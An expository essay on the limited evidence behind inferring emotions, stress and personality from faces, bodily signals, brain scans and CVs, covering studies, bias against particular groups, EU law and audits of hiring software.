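A scowl therefore triples the probability of anger, from 5% to 16%, but staff who approach scowling customers will still be wrong about five times in six. With the costs used earlier, 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a missed case, the shop should flag customers only if the probability of anger is above 20%. Flagging every scowl would cost 450, made up of 190 for the false alarms and 260 for the 65 angry customers who don't scowl. Flagging nobody would cost 400.

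These figures assume that the software detects scowls perfectly. Better cameras and more training data cannot improve on the 16%, because the remaining error comes from inferring anger from a scowl. A test against the annotators' labels would not reveal this error if the annotators call every scowl "angry".

### More than six categories

Some defenders of basic emotion theory think its critics are attacking an old version. *What Basic Emotion Theory Really Says* (Keltner, Tracy and colleagues, 2019) objects to a narrow focus on six emotions and their facial expressions. Dacher Keltner and Alan Cowen have argued for more than 20 categories of emotion, including awe, embarrassment and sympathy, which people express with the voice and body as well as the face. They do not expect every angry person to scowl, and they allow for categories that blend into one another and vary somewhat between cultures.

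They have a good deal of evidence for this richer picture. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* describes a large experiment from the same research programme, in which people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 videos and reported at least 21 distinct kinds of emotional experience. Facial movements had largely the same meanings across the cultures, and the researchers could predict the average experience of each video from viewers' faces with high accuracy.

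*Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025) also supports the view that faces show more than general pleasure or excitement. The study recorded viewers' faces and compared a classifier's outputs with the emotion label of each video, using normalized mutual information, which is 0 when two groupings are unrelated and 1 when they match exactly. Sorting the outputs into five clusters gave a score of 0.42, compared with 0.08 for two clusters. However, the classifier already had five outputs, so the test started from a scheme close to the one it supported.

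Predicting a group's average experience from their faces is much easier than predicting one person's. Suppose that 35% of viewers smile at a funny clip and 10% smile at a dull one. With a hundred viewers for each clip, it's easy to tell which clip was funny by counting smiles, but a single viewer who isn't smiling could easily be watching either. The experiment that predicted average experience so well also found high variability among individuals.

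A company comparing two versions of an advertisement may need only averages, but the shop needs to know about one customer. It could use the longer list of emotions, which would give annotators options such as "confusion" and "embarrassment". They would then call fewer people angry for want of a better word, but the labels would still be their impressions.

### The same brain scans with and without the categories

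Researchers have also looked for emotion categories in the brain. One dispute over this work illustrates theory-laden observation, in which the theory guiding researchers as they collect, label or analyse data shapes what they find. In 2020 Horikawa and colleagues published fMRI scans of five people who had each watched 2,196 short silent clips, chosen to evoke 34 emotions. The data set has no record of what these five people felt. Instead, the researchers used ratings that Cowen and Keltner had collected from other viewers. Between 9 and 17 people rated each clip.

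Several steps in the main analysis favoured the categories. The ratings ran from 0 to 100, but the researchers converted every rating above 0 to 1, so slight anger counted as much as intense anger. They averaged the results across raters and kept only the parts of the brain whose activity the ratings predicted best. They then sorted each person's scans into 27 clusters, because Cowen and Keltner had found 27 categories in the ratings. The clusters corresponded to the emotion ratings, which seemed to support the categories.

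Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, repeated the clustering with fewer assumptions. They compressed more than a million measurements per clip, taken from the whole brain, into 279 values that kept at least 95% of the variation. For each person, they tried models with up to 30 clusters and chose the number that best balanced fit against complexity. That number was between 11 and 14, depending on the person.

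These clusters were almost unrelated to the emotion ratings. Westlin and colleagues report that every normalized mutual information value was below 0.01, but they also give a mean of 0.0141. These figures cannot both be correct, though both are close to zero. The *Emotion* page of Lisa Feldman Barrett's Affective Science Lab lists the reanalysis only as a preprint.

Westlin and colleagues conclude that each person's brain activity had its own structure. They report as evidence that a cluster from one person shared on average only 7.3% of its clips with a cluster from another. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average would be only 8.3% even if two people's scans fell into exactly the same 12 clusters, since each cluster would match one of the other person's completely and the other 11 not at all. A more informative result is that two of the five participants had no cluster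 that overlapped by even 40% with anyone else's.

Differences between people would also mean little if the method grouped the clips differently on each run. To check this, the team ran each model ten times and calculated the Rand index, the share of all pairs of clips that two groupings either both put in the same cluster or both put in different clusters. The average was 0.85 out of 1, which they took as a sign of stability. But two random groupings into 12 equal clusters would also score about 0.85, because they would put 1/144 of pairs together in both and 121/144 apart in both. The score therefore gives little assurance of stability unless the real clusters were very unequal in size.

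The clusters also shared far more information with the scanning session (0.19) than with the emotion ratings, so they may partly reflect the state of the scanner or the participant that day.

The reanalysis is therefore stronger evidence against the original conclusion than for its own. The match between brain clusters and emotion categories disappeared when Westlin and colleagues did not build the categories into the analysis. It remains unclear whether each person has a distinct and stable set of emotional brain patterns, and data from five participants could hardly settle the question. Westlin's team did not redo two other analyses, in which Horikawa's team predicted the ratings from brain activity and brain activity from the ratings.

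The team also started from a theory, the theory of constructed emotion, which one of its members, Barrett, developed. It holds that "anger" covers episodes that vary with the person and the situation. Westlin and colleagues say openly that this view led them to expect variation. Cowen, on the other side, founded Hume AI, which sells software for measuring emotional expression.

### Whose faces the software misreads

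A system built on these labels can make more mistakes about some groups than others. Lauren Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018) tested two commercial products on official photographs of professional basketball players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players, even when their smiles were equally broad. Microsoft's software rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as the smiles widened.

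No one asked the players how they felt, so the comparison cannot show how many ratings were wrong. But the pattern fits a problem with forced labels, where annotators rely on their stereotypes when a face is unclear.

The errors can also vary by culture. In the experiment with 2,185 videos, many expressions in Japan were more nuanced than those in North America and Europe, so a classifier trained on American faces might miss feelings that Japanese viewers would notice. The same expression can also mean different things in different cultures. Barrett and colleagues report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea and Maori in New Zealand read the wide-eyed, gasping face, which the theory assigns to fear, as a threat or anger.

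The standard recipes may also fail for autistic people. *Facial Expression Production in Autism* (Trevisan, Hoskyn and Birmingham, 2018) combined earlier studies and found that autistic participants made facial expressions less often and for less time than other participants, though not less intensely. A system that treats a still face as a sign of low interest would tend to underrate them. This is a prediction from human studies, and a company would have to test its product to learn the size of the effect.

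The same assumption has shaped treatment for autistic people, which often includes practice in matching standard faces to emotion words. Barrett and colleagues note that this training does not carry over well to real life.

### What European law forbids and leaves legal

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44, which explains the ban, expresses serious concerns about the scientific basis of such systems. It lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalizability, the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues identified in 2019. It also cites the risk of discrimination and the imbalance of power at work and in schools.

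The scientific objections also apply to emotion recognition in shops, but the ban does not cover customers. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission gives the example of a call centre, which may not track its employees' emotions but may, under this article, analyse whether callers are angry or impatient. The hypothetical shop could therefore scan its customers, provided the software did not also analyse the emotions of cashiers in the same picture. The act classes permitted emotion recognition as high-risk and requires whoever uses it to inform the people exposed to it. Data protection law also applies.

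The law's definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing patterns, so it excludes a program that guesses at feelings from the words of an email. Pain and tiredness don't count as emotions, so the systems carmakers use to detect drowsy drivers are excluded too. Detecting an obvious smile or frown is also outside the definition unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. Like FACS, the law distinguishes between describing a movement and interpreting it.

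Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI*, an article about the actors study, mentions companies that used such systems to gauge children's emotions while they learn, judge job candidates and guess airline passengers' intentions. The EU ban now covers classrooms, and the Commission's guidelines extend it to recruitment. Other provisions apply to airline passengers because the airport is not their workplace.

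Microsoft once advertised software for recognizing emotions that it described as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". In 2022 it announced that it would withdraw the feature from general use, citing the lack of scientific consensus on the definition of emotions. Amazon has kept emotion labels in its Rekognition service, but warns in the documentation that they describe a face's appearance and not the person's internal state. A shop that alerts staff when a face is labeled "angry" is making the inference that Amazon warns against. Uses that the ban does not cover, such as testing advertisements on viewers and monitoring drivers, still have a market in 2026.

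## Body and brain signals used as evidence of mental states

Faces reveal little about mental states, so designers may look for better evidence inside the body. Wristbands, chest straps and headsets can record sweat, heartbeats and brain activity, and software can turn the recordings into scores for stress, attention or calm. Calling a score "stress" is a claim about the mind that goes beyond the physical signals the sensors recorded.

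| Signal | What the sensor records | What a designer may call it | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | How easily the skin carries a small current, which increases with sweating | Stress, fear, deception | Heat, exercise, surprise, excitement |
| Heart-rate variability (HRV) | How much the time between heartbeats varies | Stress, recovery, safety | Breathing, metabolism, time of day |
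| EEG | Voltages on the scalp | Attention, boredom | Blinks, tense muscles, drowsiness |
| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) | How much near-infrared light returns through the scalp, which depends on oxygen in the blood | Mental effort | Blood flow in the scalp, other mental activity in the same region |

Some of these names depend on several assumptions. A designer who treats a rise in skin conductance as a sign of lying has to assume that the sweat glands are responding to fear, that the fear is of being caught, and that honest people don't feel anything similar. An honest suspect who is afraid that nobody will believe her would be wrongly judged to be lying.

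### Reverse inference

All these names depend on reverse inference, which means inferring a mental state from a signal, as when someone reads anger from a scowl. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack criticized the practice in 2006, when it was common in brain imaging. *When fixing problems kills personal development* recounts a classic example. Early experiments found that a brain region called the anterior cingulate responds to cognitive conflict, as in the Stroop task of naming ink colours. Many papers then treated activity there as a sign of conflict in other tasks. Later work showed that physical or mental effort activates the same region even without conflict.

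Predicting brain activity from what a person sees is much safer than inferring a mental state from brain activity. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, so a researcher who shows someone these pictures can predict the activity. But learning, surprise and attention activate the amygdala too, so the activity alone doesn't show that the person saw a fearful face or felt afraid. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* uses this example to warn against treating fNIRS signals from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, as a measure of how hard someone is thinking.

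*Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* applies Bayes' rule to brain activity. This is the same rule that gave the shop its 16% for scowling customers. It divides by how often a signal occurs for any reason, so the more causes a signal has, the weaker it is as evidence of any one mental state. The result also depends on how common the mental state is, which varies with what the person is doing, so the same signal can be good evidence in one setting and poor evidence in another.

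Suppose a cashier wears a wristband that reports stress whenever her skin conductance rises, and we divide her day into 100 short periods. She is stressed in 10 of them, and her skin conductance rises in 8 of those. It also rises in 18 of the 20 periods she spends carrying boxes, 9 of the 20 when she is laughing or startled, and 5 of the 50 quiet periods. The wristband reports stress in 40 periods and is right in 8 of them, or 20%.

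The manufacturer may have tested the wristband in a laboratory, where volunteers spent 50 periods on a stressful task and 50 sitting quietly. At the same rates, skin conductance would rise in 40 of the stressful periods and 5 of the quiet ones, so the wristband would be right 89% of the times it reported stress. The same sensor is right more often in the laboratory because stress is more common there and nobody is carrying boxes. Adding a motion sensor to screen out rises caused by carrying boxes would increase the share of correct stress reports in the shop from 20% to 36%.

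Some reverse inferences are sound. *When fixing problems kills personal development* calls it overly pessimistic to reject them all, and a signal can be good evidence of a mental state if it has few other causes. Researchers can also combine data from many experiments to learn how selectively a brain region responds. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* recommends this because an analysis of a single experiment may only identify the task the participants were doing. The combined data still cover only the tasks in those experiments, and few brain imaging experiments involve, for example, working in a shop.

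### Whether each emotion has its own bodily pattern

A combination of signals could be more specific to one mental state than any single signal. Many things raise the heart rate, but if anger always produced its own mixture of changes in heart rate, breathing and sweating, a wristband with enough sensors could recognize it. Basic emotion theory predicts such patterns, which psychologists often compare to fingerprints.

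*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) tested the prediction by combining 202 laboratory studies. In each, researchers used methods such as films or imagined scenes to evoke emotions in adults from the general population. They measured activity in the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, sweat glands and other organs without conscious effort. The paper estimated the average change in each measure for each emotion and used a pattern classifier to look for combinations of changes.

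Emotions did affect the body, and the average response increased for 59.4% of the measures, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Results for the same emotion also varied between studies. For 54% of the average effects, differences between studies accounted for a moderate to substantial part of the variability, and how researchers evoked the emotion explained little of it. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced the estimated effects.

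The psychologist Robert Levenson, who argues that different emotions produce distinct bodily patterns, has a serious reply to findings like these. As Siegel and colleagues describe his position, still pictures may evoke emotions too weak to produce the full bodily response, which should appear when an emotion is strong enough, as it can be in real life. Other defenders of this view attribute the variation to people controlling their emotions, differences between nervous systems, or measurement error.

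Levenson could be right, since looking at a photograph of a snake is very different from stepping on one. The method of evoking the emotion mattered little, but that doesn't refute him if nearly all laboratory methods evoke emotion too weakly to produce the pattern. But Siegel and colleagues object that if every failure to find the pattern is put down to weak emotion or error, it is hard for any evidence to count against the theory. A designer who relies on Levenson's reply also can't cite the laboratory studies as support, and would have to show that the pattern appears in strong everyday emotions, while people walk, talk and climb stairs.

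Siegel's team, which includes Lisa Feldman Barrett, interprets the variation using her theory of constructed emotion. In this theory, the body prepares for what a person is about to do, so the heart responds differently in someone who shouts in anger than in someone who freezes. If so, a wristband trained on people who shout when angry would learn to detect shouting rather than anger.

### How polyvagal theory turns a heart rhythm into safety

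Polyvagal theory, which the American psychologist Stephen Porges developed in the 1990s, links a bodily signal to a mental state more specifically. The vagus is a long nerve that connects the brainstem with the heart, gut and other organs. Among other effects, it slows the heart. The theory assigns different roles to two areas of the brainstem where vagal fibres begin.

According to the theory, fibres from the nucleus ambiguus in mammals calm the heart in coordination with the face and head muscles that people use to speak, listen and make expressions. Porges calls this arrangement the Social Engagement System. Fibres from the other area, the dorsal motor nucleus, may slow the heart severely when an animal freezes in extreme danger. The three main states in the theory are relaxed, mobilized for action, and immobilized. *The vagal paradox* proposes that the state of the autonomic nervous system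 supports either sociability and feelings of safety or defence and feelings of threat.

Researchers cannot easily measure vagal activity directly in a healthy person, so they estimate it from the part of heart-rate variability that follows breathing. The heart speeds up a little on the in-breath and slows down on the out-breath, a pattern called respiratory sinus arrhythmia, or RSA. If the average time between beats is 0.85 seconds on the in-breath and 0.95 seconds on the out-breath, a simple measure of RSA is the difference, 0.10 seconds. Porges recalls in *The polyvagal theory* that in 1992 he proposed using an RSA-based estimate of vagal activity as an index of vulnerability to stress.

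A designer who uses polyvagal theory can turn heart-sensor data into a safety score through three inferences: respiratory sinus arrhythmia (RSA) indicates how active the fibres from the nucleus ambiguus are, their activity indicates that the Social Engagement System is working, and a person whose Social Engagement System is working feels safe. The theory makes each inference seem natural, but someone could accept the first and reject the other two.

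Clinicians already draw similar connections. In *The Relevance of Heart Rate Variability for Hypnotherapy and Psychotherapy*, Moss (2026) links higher variability with social engagement, compassion and a "sense of safety". *Heart rate variability in police research* includes polyvagal theory among the frameworks for understanding how officers' bodies respond to threat. Neither paper documents a commercial wearable or AI system that relies on the theory. A buyer would have to ask the maker of a "safety" or "calm" score whether it relies on polyvagal theory.

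The police review also reports that people who train with HRV biofeedback, typically by breathing slowly, can greatly increase their heart rate variability while their average heart rate hardly changes. The review attributes this to two functions of the vagus becoming separated. Whatever the explanation, a wristband that equated higher variability with greater safety would rate people as safer because they had slowed their breathing.

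### The charge that the theory is untenable

In February 2026, Grossman, Ackland and colleagues published *Why the Polyvagal Theory Is Untenable* in *Clinical Neuropsychiatry*. They assessed five foundations of polyvagal theory: respiratory sinus arrhythmia as a direct measure of the brain's vagal signals to the heart, the functions of two brainstem areas, the evolution of the vagus, the claim that mammals are socially distinctive, and the theory's interpretation of older physiological research. All 39 authors agreed that current knowledge does not support the theory's major claims and in several cases contradicts them.

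Paul Grossman, the lead author, explained some of the objections in an interview with InSight+ (2026), an Australian medical newsletter. He said the dorsal motor nucleus mainly influences the gut and has little effect on heart rate in most mammals studied. Studies of people who freeze and feel detached from themselves usually find little or no change in heart rate, whereas the theory suggests there should be a large drop. He also called RSA an imperfect index because it reflects how the vagus coordinates heartbeats with breathing and only approximates the nerve's total effect on the heart.

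The signers' unanimity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because scientists who disagreed were unlikely to have signed. Grossman has criticized the theory for about two decades, and he chose whom to invite. But supporters of the theory cite papers by many of the 39 scientists he invited, and only one declined, because of unfamiliarity with the theory. Other laboratories can also check the physiology behind the signers' objections about the heart and brainstem.

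Porges (2026), in *When a Critique Becomes Untenable*, replied in the same issue that the critics had attacked a theory he does not hold. He accuses them of confusing anatomy with function and of treating the theory as only a claim about a measurement. In his view, finding similar nerves in other vertebrates doesn't show that those nerves work together as they do in mammals. He adds that he identified several of these misreadings nearly two decades earlier.

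Porges (2026) developed his reply later that year in *The mammalian regulatory architecture*. He writes that the theory claims mammalian evolution changed how the separate components work together, and that it never claimed the components exist only in mammals. He says that no one has yet directly tested the anatomical part of this hypothesis in humans. According to him, the dorsal pathway contributes to severe slowing of the heart only in some species and at some stages of development, and this contribution should not be inferred from behaviour alone.

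Porges is right that finding a nerve in a lizard doesn't show how it works with other nerves in a person. But an untested claim about how those nerves work together is weak support for a product. He has also been inconsistent about what could refute the theory. His reply refers to the theory's explicit conditions of falsifiability, while an earlier paper, *Polyvagal Theory*, says the theory was not proposed to be "proven" or "falsified", but to be informed and modified by research.

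The two sides agree on the limits of RSA as a measure, which is the most useful part of the dispute for a designer. Porges now writes that RSA is not a measure of all vagal activity, and not "a direct readout of a broader Social Engagement System". He also distinguishes a safe environment, the judgment that it is safe, the feeling of safety and the state of the body, and says that none can substitute for another. A safety score based on RSA alone therefore lacks support even from Porges, who developed the theory.

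Heart data could still be useful if the theory were rejected. Grossman and colleagues note other explanations of how vagal activity relates to psychological processes, and Grossman told InSight+ that the critique was not meant to dismiss body-based therapies. A breathing exercise may help someone relax even if the usual explanation for it is wrong.

### Bodies that the sensors leave out

Bias can enter before software interprets a signal, because sensors may work less well for some people than for others. EEG electrodes need steady contact with the scalp, which can be hard to get through coarse, curly hair, braids or cornrows. Choy, Baker and Stavropoulos (2021), in *Systemic Racism in EEG Research*, explain how this makes it harder for researchers to recruit Black Americans and keep them in studies. They reviewed 81 papers from 2019. Only five included Black participants, and none of the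 papers clearly stated whether those participants' data remained in the analysis after quality checks. Louis, Webster and colleagues (2022), in *Hair me out*, extend the criticism to other methods that require access to hair or scalp.

EEG equipment can work with Black hair. Nautilus' *Neuroscience Has a Race Problem* quotes Carla Bailey, a neurophysiologist in Cape Town, as saying she has trouble recording EEG from people with Black hair only when they keep in extensions that cover the scalp. Engineers have also designed electrodes that fit between cornrows. But a company that sells a headset for people to put on themselves can't count on a trained technician to prepare the wearer's hair.

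Fitness watches, hospital pulse oximeters and fNIRS headsets all take their readings with light. Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs some of that light, so the signal tends to be noisier for people with darker skin. A watch that calculates heart-rate variability from this signal could count some of the noise as variation in the heartbeat, and the error would carry over to any mental state inferred from it.

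Researchers who measure skin conductance may exclude people from the analysis after recording them. In a typical fear-learning experiment, participants see two images, one of which is sometimes paired with a mild electric shock. Participants who have learned which image predicts the shock should sweat more when they see it. Researchers often exclude people whose skin conductance is too low to measure, as well as "non-learners", whose responses to the two images do not differ. Across five samples from such experiments, Black participants were more likely than white participants to be excluded because of low or unmeasurable responses.

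The label "non-learner" depends on the assumption that anyone who has learned to fear something will sweat at the sight of it. Black participants can learn to tell the images apart. Researchers have suggested that skin pigmentation or the distribution of sweat glands affects the recording, but life experience may also contribute. In one sample, white participants responded more strongly to threat than Black participants, and the gap narrowed after researchers adjusted for income, neighbourhood disadvantage and exposure to violence. Better electrodes should help if the sensor is the cause, but if hardship changes the response itself, they would record the difference more accurately and software that interpreted a small response as calm would still be wrong.

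Discarding unusable recordings also makes a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose an attention monitor correctly classifies 90% of usable recordings in every group. It can use 90% of recordings from people with straight hair but only 60% from people with tightly coiled hair. It then gives a correct answer in 81% of attempts for people with straight hair and 54% for people with tightly coiled hair. A report that leaves out the unusable recordings would show 90% for both groups. Treating missing data as inattention would be worse, because the monitor would then label people inattentive when their hair had prevented a usable recording.

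### Brain scans as tests for mental illness

Psychiatry has tried reverse inference on a large scale. Researchers train models on the brain scans of people with and without a diagnosis, such as depression or schizophrenia, hoping to diagnose new patients from a scan. Reviewers who searched for studies published between 1990 and March 2022 found 555 such models. They rated 461 of them (83.1%) at high risk of bias on PROBAST, a standard checklist for prediction models, and judged none suitable for use in clinics.

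"Bias" here means flaws in a study that are likely to distort its results, rather than unfairness to a group. A high risk of bias doesn't prove that a particular result is wrong. The flaws were mostly in the analysis. The sample was too small for 398 models (71.7%), a serious problem because even the more reliable links between brain and behaviour are weak. In addition, 550 models (99.1%) did not adequately account for the complexity of the data. On average, the papers reported only 61.2% of the details that the reviewers looked for.

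None of the studies had examined calibration, which is whether a model's probabilities match how often the condition actually occurs. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 30% probability of depression to each of 100 people, about 30 of them should have it. Without calibration, a clinic cannot sensibly choose the probability at which to act, because a reported 30% might correspond to 10% or 60% among its own patients. Even an accurate model can give misleading probabilities, since good accuracy only requires putting most people on the correct side of 50%.

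These weaknesses also appear outside brain-scan research. *Methodological and Quality Flaws in the Use of Artificial Intelligence* examined AI in mental health research and found a high risk of bias in 139 of 153 analyses and a low risk in only 5. *Sampling inequalities affect generalization of neuroimaging-based diagnostic classifiers in psychiatry* assessed 476 studies with 118,137 participants in total. It identifies poor performance on new groups as a major obstacle to clinical use and examines how unevenly studies sample the world's regions.

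A larger and more varied sample would still leave the problem of multiple causes. If most patients in the training data take medication and the healthy volunteers do not, a model could separate the groups by detecting effects of the drugs. It might also use head movement if patients find it harder to lie still in the scanner. Distinguishing patients from healthy volunteers is also easier than a psychiatrist's task, which is usually to work out what is wrong with someone who is already unwell. A more useful test would include only clinic patients who have not started treatment, and measure how well the model distinguishes depression from other conditions that might have led them to seek help.

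## Personality traits used as targets in hiring systems

Hiring software often scores applicants on personality, meaning lasting tendencies in behaviour rather than passing states such as stress. Suppose a chain of shops gets 2,000 applications for 50 cashier jobs. It buys a program that estimates from each CV how conscientious the applicant is, then ranks the applicants by that estimate.

The score helps the shop only if four claims are true:

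1. People differ in conscientiousness, and the differences last.
2. A questionnaire can measure these differences. The program depends on this because it learned from the CVs of people who had filled one in.
3. A CV contains enough evidence to estimate the questionnaire's result.
4. Conscientious people do better work at these tills.

Other products use a voice, a game or a face instead of a CV, but they rely on the same chain of claims, and each claim needs its own evidence. Decades of research on personality questionnaires, for instance, don't show that a CV can replace one.

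### Traits and the questionnaires that measure them

The best-studied scheme is the Big Five, which describes people by their openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (organization and responsibility), extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). The evidence that people have lasting differences in these traits is fairly good. Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, cite research that attributes 30% to 60% of the variation in these traits to genes, which would be hard to explain if the scores reflected only passing moods.

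These traits are hard to measure. People's descriptions of themselves correlate at 0.30 to 0.41 with descriptions by peers such as co-workers, so peers see some, but far from all, of what people report about themselves. Applicants also have a reason to give answers that make them look better. Game-based tests don't remove this problem, since there are online guides to getting a desirable profile in the ones from Pymetrics (now Harver), which large banks and consulting firms have used.

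Psychologists have long disputed the use of personality tests in hiring. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) recount in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* that a 1965 review found little evidence that these tests predicted job performance. Later reviews reached the same conclusion, but employers kept using the tests. The Big Five model gained more support among psychologists in the 1990s, though some remained unconvinced.

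Humantic AI and Crystal, two hiring products that Rhea and colleagues examined, use DiSC to score applicants on Dominance, Influence, Steadiness and Conscientiousness. DiSC has much less research behind it than the Big Five, especially on hiring, and its own website says the scores are "not recommended for pre-employment screening". Humantic AI also gives Big Five scores.

Crystal reports its four DiSC scores as percentages that add up to 100. An applicant who is equally strong on all four traits would get 25% for each, and so would one who is equally weak on all four. The percentages therefore show how one applicant's traits compare with each other, but not which of two applicants is more conscientious.

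Schemes that sort people into types, such as the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, also lose information. Many people score near the middle of a trait, where a small difference in score can change their type. Someone who scores 49 out of 100 for extraversion one week and 51 the next has hardly changed, but a scheme that divides people at 50 would label her an introvert the first week and an extravert the second.

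### An audit of two products that read CVs

Humantic AI and Crystal say they can use machine learning to estimate personality from the text of a CV or LinkedIn profile. Humantic AI claimed an accuracy of 80% to 100% and Crystal claimed 80%, but neither gave enough detail for outsiders to check its figure. Crystal based its figure partly on users' own ratings, which are weak evidence because people readily accept vague, flattering descriptions of themselves.

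Rhea and colleagues tested reliability instead, which requires no access to a company's data. They recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University. Between November 2020 and September 2021, they submitted the students' CVs and LinkedIn profiles to both products, and some Twitter accounts to Humantic AI. They then changed one thing at a time, as far as possible, and compared the scores.

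Their main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put people in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Following a standard textbook, they treated 0.90 as the minimum for decisions about individuals and 0.95 as desirable. They also tested whether typical scores moved up or down, and added up how far each person's scores moved. The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlation among the traits.

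| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the CV | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| A LinkedIn link added to the CV | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of CV | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Nothing, scored again at once | 1.00 | Almost 1.00 |
| Nothing, scored again after 31 days | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.22 to 0.77 |
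| Twitter account 7 to 9 months later | Not applicable | 1.00 |

Crystal gave two students a Steadiness score of about 30 when the CV was plain text and about 60 when it was a PDF. For two others, the difference went the other way. No student scored between 40 and 50, so a trivial change in the input could move someone from one side of this range to the other, much as a small change in a trait can move someone from one personality type to another.

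Humantic AI's correlations were low after the auditors added a link because the software took information from LinkedIn when a document contained both a LinkedIn address and an email address. It also connected the two addresses permanently, so the auditors could then submit a page that was blank except for the email address and get the same personality profile. The median extraversion score was 4.1 out of 10 without the link and 6.4 with it, so applicants who left it out would have looked less outgoing.

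Crystal scored the CVs and LinkedIn profiles on the same day, so each student's actual Dominance was the same for both, but the rank correlation between the two sets of Dominance scores was only 0.23. If CVs and profiles are equally good evidence of Dominance and their errors are unrelated, neither score can correlate with the trait itself at more than √0.23, or about 0.48. Humantic AI's correlation for Dominance was 0.09, which gives a limit of 0.30.

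Both products let employers rank applicants scored from CVs alongside applicants scored from profiles, which makes sense only if the two kinds of score are interchangeable. It would therefore be a weak defence to say that a CV and a profile show different sides of a person. A better defence is that the students were much alike, which lowers correlations. A more varied group might have produced higher ones, though employers also usually choose among people with similar backgrounds.

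Passing the audit would not have shown that the products measured personality, because a program that rated people by the number of letters in their surname would pass every test in the table. Humantic AI's scores for 21 Twitter accounts did not change in 7 to 9 months, but among 20 students, the correlations between scores from Twitter and scores from CVs ranged from −0.52 to 0.23.

The audit describes the products as they were in 2020 and 2021, and the companies may have changed their models since. Hilke Schellmann, one of the auditors, also found that automated phone-interview software gave scores for English competency to people who spoke only German or Chinese. HireVue, a large vendor, once promised "excellent insight" into personality traits and other qualities from video interviews, according to slides by Guenzel and colleagues. Their 2025 paper says the algorithms that firms use to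 judge personality are still largely proprietary and opaque. Buyers should ask for a validation study of the current version on people like their own applicants.

### How well the traits predict performance

Even a perfect measure of conscientiousness would help an employer only if conscientious people did the job better. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined decades of research and concluded that psychologists had overestimated how well many hiring methods predict job performance.

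The overestimates came from a correction for "range restriction". If a company hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores will be close together, and the correlation between score and performance will look weaker than it is among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. But they had also applied the large adjustment to the studies of existing employees, which made up about 80% of the total. Employers had mostly chosen these people in other ways, so the range of their scores had hardly narrowed.

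The table shows the revised correlations with job performance from Sackett and colleagues. The last column gives the chance that, of two random applicants, the one with the higher score performs better on the job. For normally distributed scores and performance, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation.

| Measure | Correlation with performance | Chance of picking the better of two |
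|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 60% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.19 | 56% |
| Extraversion | 0.10 | 53% |
| Agreeableness | 0.10 | 53% |
| Emotional stability | 0.09 | 53% |
| Openness | 0.05 | 52% |

An influential 1998 summary put the correlation between conscientiousness and job performance at 0.31. Other psychologists have argued that Sackett's team now corrects too little, but the choice of correction matters less for personality than for cognitive ability. With the older correction, the average correlation for conscientiousness in the same studies would be 0.26.

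Conscientiousness predicts job performance better, with a correlation of 0.25, when the questionnaire asks how people behave at work rather than in general. A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), notes that measures specific to a job, such as structured interviews and knowledge tests, tend to predict performance better than general traits do. It also raises the average correlation for conscientiousness slightly, to 0.21, and estimates that the true correlation is below 0.02 in about one setting in ten. The shop therefore can't be very confident from the average that conscientiousness predicts performance at its own tills.

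A weak predictor can still be worth using alongside others, especially when it is cheap and there are many applicants. But all these figures are for questionnaires. Sackett and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they did not yet have comparable evidence on games, recorded video interviews and software that scores text.

### Personality from a photograph

The third claim is hardest to support for faces, because a face contains no record of what a person has done. Physiognomy, the practice of judging character from appearance, goes back to ancient Greece and China. *Essays on Physiognomy* by the Swiss writer Johann Caspar Lavater popularized it in Europe in the late 1700s. *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy* describes the harm that followed, including an 1898 British report that encouraged teachers to pick out "feeble-minded" children by whether they looked "stupid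 or bright".

In *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to predict volunteers' answers to a personality questionnaire from photographs of their faces. They used 31,367 photographs from 12,447 volunteers. The correlations between the predictions and the volunteers' answers ranged from 0.14 to 0.36.

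If a photograph predicts job performance only through conscientiousness as the questionnaire measures it, its expected correlation with performance is the photograph's correlation with conscientiousness multiplied by conscientiousness's correlation with performance. Even with the highest of these figures, that is 0.36 × 0.19, or about 0.07. An employer choosing between two applicants on this basis would pick the better worker about 52% of the time.

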